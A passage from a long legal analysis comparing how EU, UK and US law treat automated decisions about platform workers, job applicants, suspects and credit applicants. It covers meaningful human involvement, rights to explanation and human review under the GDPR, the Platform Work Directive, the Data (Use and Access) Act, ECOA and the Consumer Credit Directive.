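PPC Land (2026) reports that Uber has appealed against the fine and is still fighting two earlier Dutch fines. Uber also faces a collective action in the Netherlands, in which the foundation WIE International argues that its automated pay-setting and ride allocation breach Article 22. Uber may find it hard to add human review to those two processes, since an employee could hardly consider every fare while the passenger waits.

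### The Platform Work Directive

The EU has since written a rule for this kind of work that doesn't depend on the word "solely". The Platform Work Directive, (EU) 2024/2831, covers companies that organise work through an app or website and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. Under Article 10, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, and any other decision that does equivalent harm. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this rule has no exceptions for contract or consent. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) calls it a ban on firing by algorithm.

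The rule covers suspensions as well as dismissals, so it would apply to the temporary blocks for which the Dutch regulator fined Uber. A drawback is that a platform may have to leave a suspect account open until an employee has time to look at it.

Article 10 also requires a platform to have enough staff to oversee its systems. These staff must have the competence, training and authority to override an automated decision, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so.

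Under Article 11, the worker can afterwards demand an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported, and discuss it with a contact person at the company. If the platform suspends him, closes his account or refuses to pay him for work, it must give him written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. He can then ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. Because the article includes decisions that a system merely supported, a driver keeps his right to an explanation even if a person genuinely reviewed the decision. Metikoš had objected that drivers lost that right under the 2023 rulings when the review was genuine.

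These rules generally protect self-employed people as well as employees. However, Article 11 does not cover anyone who counts as a business user under a separate EU regulation on online platforms, which has its own rules on giving reasons and handling complaints. Some self-employed drivers may be business users.

Workers have less protection against deductions like Ola's than against account closures. A worker who is refused payment is entitled to reasons and a review, but a person has to make the initial decision only if the harm is equivalent to a suspension.

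The directive does not specify how much thought a person must give a decision to have "taken" it. An employee in Kraków who confirmed every fraud signal with a click could be said to have taken each decision. The rules on training and authority and the duty to give reasons make that argument harder, but they neither set a minimum review time nor require the reviewer to hear the driver first. National courts will probably face the same question as the Amsterdam judges, and they are free to ask for the same evidence.

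They can do so only where the directive has become national law. Only four of the 27 member states met the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (2026). Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) lists them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employee status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had put parts of the directive into force, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026).

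In late November, Human Rights Watch counted eight governments, including Germany's, that had not published a draft. The European Commission can take late governments to the Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay in carrying out a directive on whistle-blowers. But a driver generally cannot invoke a directive against a private company until his own country has passed a law to carry it out, so in most of the EU he still has to argue about Article 22. Three of the four drivers who started the Amsterdam case had worked in England, where the directive will not apply.

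## The United Kingdom's statutory test of meaningful human involvement

If Uber closed a London driver's account today, the driver would have to rely on UK law, which has differed from EU law on automated decisions since 5 February 2026. After Brexit the UK kept the GDPR, including Article 22, as the UK GDPR. Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with four new ones, 22A to 22D.

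### From a ban to safeguards

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". This wording rules out the argument that any human click is enough, which regulators and courts previously had to reject by interpreting the word "solely". But Parliament did not define "meaningful", so a British court would still have to ask what the staff had contributed, as the Amsterdam judges did.

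Parliament wrote a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An officer who approves everything by reflex still has that opportunity. Because the same section uses different words for everyone else, a court has good reason to require more than a chance to intervene when a bank or an employer makes the decision.

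The general ban, with its three exceptions, no longer applies. An organisation may now generally make solely automated decisions with significant effects if it has a lawful basis for using the data and provides the four safeguards in Article 22C. It must give the person information about the decision and enable her to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A lender, for example, no longer has to show that it needs automation to enter into a loan contract.

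Article 22B keeps two restrictions. First, an organisation may automate a significant decision that uses sensitive data only if the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the data behind it, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. Second, an organisation that relies on "recognised legitimate interests" to justify using the data may not automate the decision. These interests are a set of pre-approved public-interest purposes that spare an organisation the usual assessment of how its use of data affects people.

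The reform also gives lenders less reason to pretend that a person made a decision. A token reviewer used to help a lender avoid both a ban on automated decisions and the duties that come with them. Now, unless the decision uses sensitive data, she helps it avoid only the duties. Some incentive remains because the required safeguards cost more as the number of refusals grows. For an insurer that uses health records, the incentive is about as strong as before.

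### Profiling and the ministers' power

Anyone who assesses human involvement must consider how far the organisation relied on profiling to reach the decision. Profiling is automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, such as reliability or health. Article 22A does not specify whether this factor counts for or against meaningful involvement. Draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains that profiling is often complex, so reviewers may find it hard to explain or challenge the outcome (*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, 2026; ADM is automated decision-making). An employee who sees that an applicant missed two payments can form her own opinion, but if she sees only a score that a model built from hundreds of variables, she has to do much more before her involvement is meaningful.

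Article 22D lets the Secretary of State, the responsible government minister, make regulations providing that "there is, or is not, to be taken to be meaningful human involvement" in particular kinds of case. A minister could use this power to declare that approving rejections in bulk never counts, or that a trained employee's approval always counts, even if it took ten seconds. The Secretary of State can also make regulations on which effects are "similarly significant". Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations.

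Ministers may add to the safeguards by regulation but may not amend Article 22C itself. This gives limited protection, because Article 22C applies only to solely automated decisions. If ministers set a low bar for meaningful human involvement, fewer decisions would count as solely automated, and many people would lose the safeguards. There is a reasonable argument for letting ministers define the term, since a precise regulation would give lenders and courts more certainty than the word "meaningful" does. But this power makes the British test easier to change than a definition written into the Act.

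### The regulator's draft guidance

The ICO's draft, published on 31 March 2026, treats a "decision" as a conclusion reached after consideration or analysis that may influence what an organisation does or engage a person's rights. Under the draft, a system that merely applies a rule that a person has set does not make a decision. The worked examples start with this distinction and go on to the human role.

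| Situation | What a person does | The ICO's view |
|---|---|---|
| A shop's system rejects certain payment cards | Chooses the accepted cards in advance | The system makes no decision |
| A lettings platform assesses someone's rental history, payments and behaviour, then allows or blocks a lease | Nothing in the individual case | The system makes a decision |
| An algorithm predicts a factory worker's productivity and sets the pay for each shift | Nothing | Solely automated, with significant effects |
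| A clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late | An HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning | Meaningful human involvement |
| A bank's profiling system decides whether to offer a higher credit limit | Looks at the case only if the customer challenges it | No meaningful human involvement |

The ICO has changed its factory example. In its previous guidance, also called *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, the system set a worker's pay using data about her output. In the new draft, it makes predictions about her. The older system looks rather like a fixed rule, which the draft would no longer treat as a decision. That could matter to a driver in the position of those who sued Ola, because a company could argue that its software had only applied a rule about invalid rides. A fixed rule can cost someone as much money as a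 prediction can, and a person affected by a wrongly recorded fact needs human review just as much.

For involvement to be meaningful, the draft expects a reviewer to:

- assess the decision at a point when she can still affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
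- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

A human reviewer should check every decision about a person. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions had no human involvement. The ICO also does not count people who only design the system or enter the data as meaningfully involved. Organisations should keep a record of what the reviewer did.

The last criterion is less demanding than the older EU guidelines, whose example has the reviewer consider *other* factors as well. Under the ICO's draft, a bank employee who carefully reread the score and the figures behind it might pass. The lateness example also seems undemanding, since the manager reviews the clocking-in data and the ICO does not mention whether she asks the employee why he was late. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave great weight to Uber's failure to contact its drivers. The lateness example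 may be right on its facts, because a warning is milder than a dismissal and a late arrival needs less interpretation than a fraud signal. But it would be a poor model for decisions in which the person affected knows something the data do not show.

### Involvement before, intervention after

The ICO uses the term human *involvement* for the human role in the threshold test and human *intervention* for the human role in review on request, which is one of the four safeguards.

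In its chapter *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the ICO expects reviewers who intervene after a decision to have similar authority and training to those involved in making it. Reviewers who intervene should also consider any new evidence from the person affected. A spot check doesn't count as intervention, because the person affected must initiate an intervention.

An organisation must respond within one month, but can take two more if the request is complex or the person has made several. That delay may be tolerable for a disputed credit limit, but a job applicant who successfully challenges a rejection after three months will probably find that the job has been filled.

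The draft is stronger on explanation. An organisation must give information about the particular decision, not just repeat its privacy notice. A refused borrower might need to know which data the lender used, what period they covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. Two of the Amsterdam drivers were still waiting for comparable information three years after they sued.

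By late November 2026 the ICO, which now uses the name Information Commission's Office, had not published the final version of its guidance on automated decisions, although it stopped taking comments on 29 May. Its *Technology* page, which lists guidance in progress, first gave spring 2026 as the publication date and later changed it to winter. *AdTech 3.0* (2026), the ICO's report on online advertising dated 13 November, still called the guidance "forthcoming", and a late-November edition of the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* also described it as forthcoming.

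The previous guidance stays available until the ICO finishes the new version. The gap does little harm on human involvement, since the old text already required it to be "active and not just a token gesture". Organisations have less guidance on the new safeguards.

A statutory code on AI and automated decisions will follow the guidance. The ICO's duty to write the code began on 12 May 2026, and it will probably not take effect before 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. Courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases, unlike the guidance. The ICO will also draw on a call for evidence about AI agents, which can take a series of actions without asking for approval at each step. The call closed on 20 November, according to TLT's *The ICO's Agentic AI Call For Evidence* (2026).

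### What employers called human oversight

The ICO examined meaningful involvement in recruitment by gathering evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, and published the results in *Recruitment rewired*. Most of the employers thought their tools supported decisions rather than made them. They explained that hiring managers had to review each candidate's score, usually on a dashboard, and manually choose who went through to the next stage.

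In the chapter *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO reports that employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. It frequently saw signs that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. At most, a person clicked to reject these candidates, and in some cases nobody intervened.

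One case study describes a tool that marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager can read every candidate's answers and has been trained to review all the scores. In practice she concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated. The manager has the authority, information and training to review these candidates properly but gives them too little attention, which an inspector could not tell from reading the employer's procedures.

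A single hiring round can therefore contain both kinds of decision. A person chose the successful candidates, but a machine rejected most of the others. The ICO contrasts this with a recruiter who reviews every candidate's scores, profile and answers, can also consult their CVs, and then decides on each candidate, so the rules don't apply to her employer.

Few employers manage to review every candidate meaningfully because it takes so much time. In another chapter, *Key findings*, the ICO describes a company that receives about 10,000 applications for 100 places. If all of those applicants reached the assessment stage, spending five minutes on each would take one recruiter about 22 weeks. Employers buy the tools to avoid that work. The ICO lets them choose whether to review every candidate properly or to accept that they are automating decisions and provide the safeguards. Many had not provided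 the safeguards because they did not think they were making automated decisions. But many already had ordinary procedures for contesting a rejection, so the second option may be feasible.

The same chapter covers "kill questions", which applicants answer with yes or no. If an applicant answers that he has no legal right to work in the UK, the system filters him out. The ICO does not consider this a decision, because the system applies a fixed rule and does not evaluate him. So an applicant who clicks the wrong box has no right under these provisions to have a person correct the mistake.

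The employers took part voluntarily, and the ICO stresses that it did not audit or investigate them. It did not name the employers or tools, study what happened to candidates, or report how many employers fell short. The finding that "many" probably rely on solely automated decisions is best read as a serious warning based on a small group. If anything, volunteers are likely to be more careful than the average employer.

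The ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), cites wider figures that look much more reassuring. Among organisations that use AI, 84% report checking its outputs, 67% report significant checking and only 2% report no oversight. These figures come from government research and are self-reported, and the employers in the recruitment study would presumably have given the same answers.

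This weakens the assessment's conclusion that true use of automated decision-making is low. In 2024, only 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data reported using it, and 10% of large ones did. The ICO infers that true use is low because many systems "retain a level of human involvement". But many organisations label their systems "decision support", and the recruitment study found that this label was often wrong. A better conclusion is that nobody knows how common solely automated decisions are, because the count depends on organisations judging their own reviewers.

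The ICO also considered describing the stages of automation in detail and stating clearly which degrees of human involvement are meaningful. It rejected this option, which also included a review of technical measures, mainly because it would take a lot of work and might overburden smaller organisations. That is understandable, but a manager with 400 candidates rated red must still work out for herself how long to spend on each one for her review to be meaningful.

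### Police and other criminal justice bodies

Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018 applies when police forces, prosecutors and other criminal justice bodies process data for law enforcement. Its original section 49 (*Law enforcement processing*, 2018) banned significant decisions based solely on automated processing unless a law required or authorised them. The same reform replaced sections 49 and 50 with sections 50A to 50D, which broadly follow the new Articles 22A to 22D.

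The test of "no meaningful human involvement" and the duty to consider profiling are the same, but section 50A covers a narrower range of effects. A decision is significant under that section only if it has an "adverse legal effect" on the person or a similarly significant adverse effect. If software dropped a case against a suspect, the decision would have a legal effect on him but not an adverse one, so the safeguards would not apply to him. The victim might argue that the same decision affected her adversely.

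Where a police force uses sensitive data, section 50B still bans solely automated decisions unless there is explicit consent or a law requires or authorises the decision. Unlike Article 22B, it does not also require a substantial public interest, and unlike the EU's equivalent rule for police, it accepts consent.

Section 50C gives people the same four safeguards as the UK GDPR, but a force can withhold them for any of five reasons:

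- to avoid obstructing an official or legal inquiry, investigation or procedure;
- to avoid prejudicing work against crime or the execution of criminal penalties;
- to protect public security;
- to safeguard national security;
- to protect the rights and freedoms of others.

The force itself must then reconsider the decision "as soon as reasonably practicable", with meaningful human involvement. Suppose software refuses a suspect a place on a scheme that keeps first offenders out of court, and telling him why would expose an investigation. An officer would have to look at the case again, but the suspect might never learn that software had decided it or that anybody had reconsidered. In that case he could not give his own account or object to a careless review. Section 50C does not itself require the officer to record her reasons. Ministers can make regulations defining meaningful involvement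 for both the original decision and the reconsideration, and those regulations may amend section 50A.

The ICO's draft guidance does not cover the police. The ICO planned a separate, more limited consultation on Part 3, and its existing police page, *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, still describes the old law. According to that page, a reviewer must analyse the decision carefully, consider all the available input and output data, and have the authority and competence to change the result. The ICO also says that police and similar bodies rarely make harmful decisions by solely automated means. That may be true, but most employers in the recruitment study also believed this about their own decisions.

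## Credit refusals: reasons in the United States, human intervention in Europe

The European and British rules described so far depend on what a person did before a decision took effect. Federal credit law in the United States instead requires a lender to tell a refused applicant the specific reasons, whether a person, a tool or both made the decision. It neither defines nor requires human review.

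In the EU, a refused borrower's rights to an explanation and to human intervention long depended on whether the refusal was solely automated. Two changes have weakened that condition. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled that a credit score can itself be the automated decision. Since 20 November 2026, a new consumer credit directive has also required a right to human intervention even if the refusal was not solely automated.

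### What an American lender must tell a refused applicant

The duty to give reasons comes from a 1976 amendment to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a 1974 law against discrimination in lending. Regulation B contains the detailed rules. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes these rules for most lenders, also publishes an official commentary on them. Refusing credit is an "adverse action", and closing an existing account or worsening its terms usually is too.

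Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender has 30 days to notify the applicant once it has all the information it normally considers. It must give her the principal reasons for a refusal or tell her that she can ask for them. Under Regulation B, it is not enough to say that she did not meet the lender's internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score.

The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. A lender cannot leave out a principal reason because the applicant may not see its connection to repaying a loan. If the age of his car was a principal reason for the refusal, the letter must list "age of automobile". But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against him. The letter can say "length of residence" without saying that he has not lived at his address long enough. Regulation B sets no number of reasons, though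 the CFPB thinks that more than four are unlikely to help.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) adds a second notice. *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*, in the Federal Reserve's *Consumer Compliance Outlook*, a publication for banks, explains when lenders must send it. The usual case is a refusal based even partly on a credit bureau's report. The lender must then name the bureau and disclose any credit score it used, with up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if the number of recent enquiries is one of them. The notice must also state that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot explain it. The applicant can get a free copy of her report and dispute any errors, which the bureau must investigate.

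A refused applicant may receive two lists that differ, because the key factors explain the bureau's score and the ECOA reasons explain the lender's refusal. The CFPB does not accept one in place of the other. The Federal Reserve's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2011) changed the model forms so that a lender can put both in one letter.

None of this requires anyone to look at the application again. If the bureau deletes a debt that was never the borrower's, her score may rise, but the lender can leave its refusal in place until she reapplies.

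### When a score and an underwriter both refuse

Regulation B divides lending methods into two types. A "credit scoring system" evaluates applicants mechanically from a few key attributes. The lender must have derived it from data on past applicants and validated it by accepted statistical methods. Every other method is a "judgmental system", including software that fails the statistical conditions, even if nobody exercises any judgment. The distinction matters for some rules about what lenders may consider, such as an applicant's age, but the duty to give reasons applies to both types.

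The lender's method of evaluating applicants affects which reasons the letter must contain. If the refusal was based on a scoring system, the reasons must come from the factors that the system scored. Under a judgmental system, they must come from the factors in the applicant's record that "the person making the decision" actually reviewed. The commentary also covers lenders that combine the two methods, as many do.

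Suppose the borrower from the earlier sections, who has just started a better-paid job, applies to an American lender with its own scorecard. Applicants with 200 points or more pass, and those below 185 fail. The lender refers those in between, in what the commentary calls a "gray band", to an underwriter, an employee who assesses applications individually. The borrower scores 194. These figures are invented, but the method for choosing reasons is one the commentary accepts.

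| Factor | Borrower's points | Average for applicants who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card balances relative to limits | 30 | 48 | −18 |
| Time in current job | 22 | 34 | −12 |
| Payment history | 52 | 55 | −3 |
| Length of residence | 40 | 31 | +9 |
| Income | 50 | 35 | +15 |
| Total | 194 | 203 | −9 |

The scorecard alone would give two main reasons for refusal, card balances and time in current job. The underwriter then reads the file, finds that the new job is a six-month contract, and refuses the loan. Because the application was neither approved nor refused on its score, the lender must take the reasons from both the scorecard and the underwriter's review. An accurate letter might list card balances, time in current job and temporary employment.

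If the borrower had scored 170, the system would have refused her, and the reasons in her letter could have come only from the scorecard. If she had scored 205 and the underwriter had still refused her, the reasons would have had to come from what the underwriter reviewed, even if the scorecard had used some of the same facts.

The lender may also compare the borrower with all applicants instead of those who barely passed. If the average applicant earns 75 points for payment history, her shortfall there becomes 23 points, and payment history might top the list. So the same refusal could lawfully produce two different letters, one giving her card balances as the main reason and the other her old missed payments.

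The gray-band rule comes closest to regulating a reviewer, because it assumes that she considered something. If the underwriter only glanced at the 194 and clicked "refuse", the lender has no honest reason to list from her review. It could invent one, which would break the rule, or send a letter with scored factors only. An examiner with access to the file could tell the difference, but the borrower couldn't, because the commentary doesn't require the lender to mark which reasons came from a person.

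### Complex algorithms and the changes since 2025

A points table makes it easy to see which factors led to a loan refusal, but a machine-learning model with thousands of variables may not. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB concluded that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit even if their algorithms prevent them from accurately identifying those reasons. This implies that a lender should not use a model for credit decisions if it cannot find out why the model rejects applicants.

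In a second circular, 2023-03, the CFPB warned lenders not to tick the nearest item on the sample forms' checklist of common reasons if it did not reflect the real reason. If a lender cut someone's credit because of where he shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

In May 2025 the CFPB, under new leadership, withdrew nearly 70 guidance documents. According to the National Consumer Law Center, the 2022 circular was among them. The agency did not necessarily think the circular was wrong, because its policy, as summarised by the law firm Krieg DeVault, was to withdraw even lawful guidance and reissue it only if that would reduce the compliance burden. The withdrawal also did not change the regulation that the circular interprets. The official commentary requires reasons to match the factors actually scored, and neither the commentary nor Regulation B has an exception for models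 that are hard to explain.

Enforcement has changed more than the rule has. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, last updated in April 2026, reports that the CFPB has dismissed most of its enforcement actions since February 2025. Applicants can still sue under ECOA, but they can rarely find out if the reasons in their refusal letters were false.

The CFPB amended Regulation B itself on 22 April 2026. According to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026), the three main changes took effect on 21 July:

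- the rule no longer supports claims of disparate impact, in which a lender is liable for a policy that hits a protected group harder even if nobody intended it;
- the ban on discouraging people from applying is narrower;
- for-profit lenders face new restrictions on special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

The agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The duty to give notice and reasons is not on Orrick's list, but the change still affects how much the notices can achieve. A letter tells an applicant why a lender refused her, but it wouldn't show her if the same scorecard refused twice as many people from another group. Disparate impact claims let people challenge such a pattern and gave lenders a reason to look for it themselves.

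### The SCHUFA ruling: a score as the decision

In the United States, a letter refusing credit must state that the credit bureau did not make the decision. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, argued in its own defence that it did not make such decisions either, but the CJEU rejected that argument.

The applicant, called OQ in the court papers, was refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. She asked the agency for the data it held and for the deletion of entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner sided with the agency. OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court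 of Justice in Luxembourg.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU applied the three conditions of Article 22 to the credit score instead of the loan refusal. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. The processing was solely automated because software alone produced the score. The effect was significant because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, an insufficient score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan "in almost all cases". The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when the score plays such a "determining role".

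The judges were worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could get an explanation from neither company. SCHUFA would not owe her one because it had made no decision, and the bank could not give her one because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

### What the ruling does to a bank's sign-off

Suppose a German bank sends every application with a low agency score to an employee, who has to sign any refusal. In one year she receives 1,000 such applications and refuses 990. Because a low score almost always leads to refusal, the agency has probably made automated decisions about these people. This is so whatever the employee did with their files, because her work comes after the scoring, which the Court counts as the decision.

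If she granted 300 of the 1,000 loans, the agency would have a much better argument that its score did not determine the result. The judgment sets no percentage. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the outcome rested on a factual finding about how banks used the score, so another court with other facts could decide differently. Showing that it also refuses people with good scores, for instance because their income is too low, seems unlikely to help a bank, because the finding concerned applicants with insufficient scores.

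The Amsterdam judges wanted to know what Uber's staff had contributed to the drivers' cases, whereas a court applying SCHUFA can start by counting how often a bank's decisions match the score. This is easier to prove, and a bank can't get round it with a well-written procedure. But it is a cruder test, because a diligent employee who judged every file independently would also agree with a very accurate score in 99% of cases, even though the bank would not be drawing on the score. A court couldn't distinguish that employee from one who defers to the score by looking at the statistics alone, but it could if the employee decided some files without the score, as the Dutch authority suggests.

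The duties also fall on a different company from the one the borrower dealt with. Scoring is now unlawful unless an exception in Article 22 applies, and the safeguards include human intervention "on the part of the controller", the organisation responsible for the processing. For the score, that is the agency. An employee there can correct a wrong entry or recalculate the score, but cannot grant the loan. Whether the borrower can also demand a human reviewer at the bank depends on whether the bank's own refusal involved a meaningful human contribution. If it did, she may have a right to a reviewer only at the agency.

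The ruling is less clear about scores that a bank calculates itself. The Court's broad reading of "decision" would cover them too. But much of its reasoning concerned the gap in protection that arises when the scorer and the lender are separate, and a bank that does both has all the information about its own scorecard.

Germany has since changed its law on scoring. According to Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung nach CCD II* (2026), a new section 37a of the federal data protection act bars companies from basing scores on age, sex, name, address or payments into and out of a bank account, among other things. People also have a right to know the criteria and their weights, which SCHUFA had refused to tell OQ.

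### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: an explanation one can contest

The CJEU returned to credit scoring in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed her as unlikely to pay. When she asked for an explanation, the information she received showed that she had very good credit. An Austrian court had already ruled that Dun & Bradstreet owed her meaningful information about the logic involved. The court that had to enforce this ruling asked the CJEU what Dun & Bradstreet had to disclose.

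According to the CJEU, CK has a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company applied to her data. The right exists mainly so that people can express their view and contest the decision, which they can't properly do without understanding the reasons for it. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so a company can't just send a complex formula or describe every step of the calculation. CK must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. The company also has to explain why its "actual" assessment differed from the more favorable one it had sent her.

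The Court suggested that such an explanation could, for example, tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. The borrower with 194 points would learn that she needed six more, and how much of her card debt she would have had to pay off to get them. The American letter would list only "card balances" as the reason, without either figure.

A company that claims that information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The Court found that an Austrian rule generally excluding access whenever it would endanger a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR.

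In April 2026 the Dutch data protection authority drafted practical advice based on the judgment. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) describes how the draft distinguishes general from personal explanations. Under the draft, organisations should provide the general explanation without being asked, usually before the decision. The personal explanation, available on request, covers the data used, the weight of each factor in the individual case and any intermediate scores. The draft also discourages words such as "may" and "possibly", after an Amsterdam court found them unclear.

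European law now entitles a refused applicant to a fuller explanation than American law does, but it covers fewer kinds of refusal. The right that CK relied on applies to solely automated decisions, whereas an American lender must give reasons to everyone it refuses, including people whose files an underwriter reviewed closely.

### A right to human intervention without the word "solely"

The second Consumer Credit Directive, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), closes most of that gap for consumer loans. Under Article 18(8), a consumer has a right to human intervention where the assessment of her creditworthiness "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". The article lists what this intervention consists of:

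- a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision;
- an opportunity for the consumer to express her own point of view to the lender;
- a review of the assessment and of the decision on the loan.

The assessment triggers the right, however carefully a person makes the final decision. In the preamble, the European Union's legislators wrote that the right should exist "whenever" the assessment involves automated processing. They justified it by the high stakes of credit scoring, which the AI Act classes as high-risk. The table compares this trigger with those of Article 22 and ECOA.

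| How the lender refuses | Specific reasons under ECOA (US) | Safeguards for solely automated decisions, GDPR Article 22 | Human intervention under Article 18(8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software refuses and nobody looks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An employee signs each refusal by reflex | Yes | Yes, if someone can show it | Yes |
| An underwriter studies a gray-band file and refuses | Yes | Probably not, as regards the lender | Yes |
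| A loan officer decides from payslips, without a scoring tool | Yes | No | Probably not |

In the third row, a European borrower used to lose her rights because the lender had handled her file properly. She now keeps them, and a lender gains nothing under Article 18(8) by adding a token reviewer before the refusal.

The last row is uncertain. "Automated processing" in data protection law covers practically anything a computer does with personal data, so a spreadsheet that adds up the applicant's income might be enough. A lender could argue that the preamble is about credit scoring. Courts will have to decide, but a lender can avoid the dispute by offering a review to everyone it refuses.

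Article 18 defines the reviewer much less precisely than the trigger for review. It sets no deadline for the review and does not specify what training or authority the reviewer needs, although a review of "the decision" would be pointless if she could not change it. It does not bar the underwriter who refused the loan from reviewing her own refusal. The directive is also meant to harmonise national laws fully, so a country that wanted to require an independent second reviewer might have to argue that the directive leaves that detail open.

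A lender may grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay as agreed, so the reviewer cannot approve a loan out of generosity. According to the preamble, a review need not lead to a loan. The borrower can therefore succeed only by changing the assessment, for example by showing that a debt is not hers or that her six-month contract has become permanent. Lenders must document the information they relied on, which should at least give the reviewer something to check.

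The lender must tell an applicant without delay that it has refused her credit. Where applicable, it must also tell her that the assessment was based on automated processing, that she has a right to human assessment, and how she can contest the decision.

The directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages. It also covers loans under €200 and many "buy now, pay later" schemes that the old rules exempted, as Legal 500's *Consumer Credit Directive II (CCD2)* (2026) explains. The right to human intervention therefore extends to very small credit decisions, such as an instant refusal at an online checkout, where hardly anyone will wait for a person to reconsider.

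National laws have adopted the right with small differences. Austria kept the word "involves", according to Fellner Wratzfeld & Partners' *The Consumer Credit Amendment Act* (2026). According to Mittelstand Cafe, the German right applies if the assessment "beruht" (is based) on automated processing, which a lender could read more narrowly. In Germany, the pay of staff who assess creditworthiness may also no longer depend on how many applications they approve, which removes a pressure to approve but not the pressure to refuse. The German financial regulator has consulted on a regulation about the expertise of these staff, but the final version had not appeared by mid-November.

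The Netherlands was late to implement the directive. Its lower house passed the implementing act on 6 October 2026, and the bill was still in the legislative process at the end of that month, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Status CCD II* (2026). As with the Platform Work Directive, consumers generally cannot rely on the directive against a private lender until their own country's law is in force.

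Arroyo Amayuelas (2025), in *Automated processing of data in the granting of credits*, argues that the directive needs the GDPR and the AI Act to complement it. The GDPR may also come to need the directive. If the Commission's proposed rewrite of Article 22 of the GDPR is revived, lenders could more easily justify full automation as necessary for a contract, but the directive's right to human intervention would survive because it does not depend on Article 22.

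### Reasons or a reviewer

American law gives every refused credit applicant reasons but no human review. The EU directive gives borrowers both if they ask. If a legislature could provide only one, there is a good case for choosing reasons.

A duty to give reasons applies to every refusal, so nobody has to define meaningful human involvement and no lender gains by pretending to have it. An examiner can check the reasons against the scorecard, which is far easier than finding out whether an employee thought about a decision before confirming it. Even before anyone complains, a lender that must state accurately why it refuses people has to understand its own model, and it may drop a factor that it would be embarrassed to disclose. An applicant who knows the reasons can dispute an error in her credit report, pay down a card or try a lender that weighs things differently. A human reviewer may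 agree with the tool out of habit or bring prejudices that the tool did not have.

The reply is that reasons change nothing without a reviewer, because the applicant learns why she was refused but nobody has to consider her response. The borrower's letter lists "time in current job". She could explain that she changed jobs for a higher salary and that her new employer has promised to extend the contract, but ECOA does not require American lenders to consider this. Correcting a credit report helps people whose data are wrong, but not someone whose data are accurate but incomplete, which was also the position of the drivers whose explanations Uber never sought.

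"Nothing" is too strong, but the objection is right about applicants like her. The CJEU's reasoning in CK's case supports it by treating the explanation as a means of contesting the decision. An explanation loses much of its value if there is nobody to hear the challenge. A reviewer is also of limited use to an applicant who does not know the reasons, because she cannot tell which of her circumstances to mention.

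Reviewing refusals on request is a better use of staff time than reviewing every one. The lender in the earlier example, whose employee spends about 83 hours a year approving 10,000 refusals, probably catches few mistakes. If 200 of the applicants ask for a review instead, the same hours allow 25 minutes for each, and those applicants bring information that the lender did not have. The other 9,800 get no review, which is Binns's objection to relying on requests. Giving specific reasons in every refusal letter would help more of them realise that they have grounds to ask for a review. Under the directive, however, consumers must request the explanation too.

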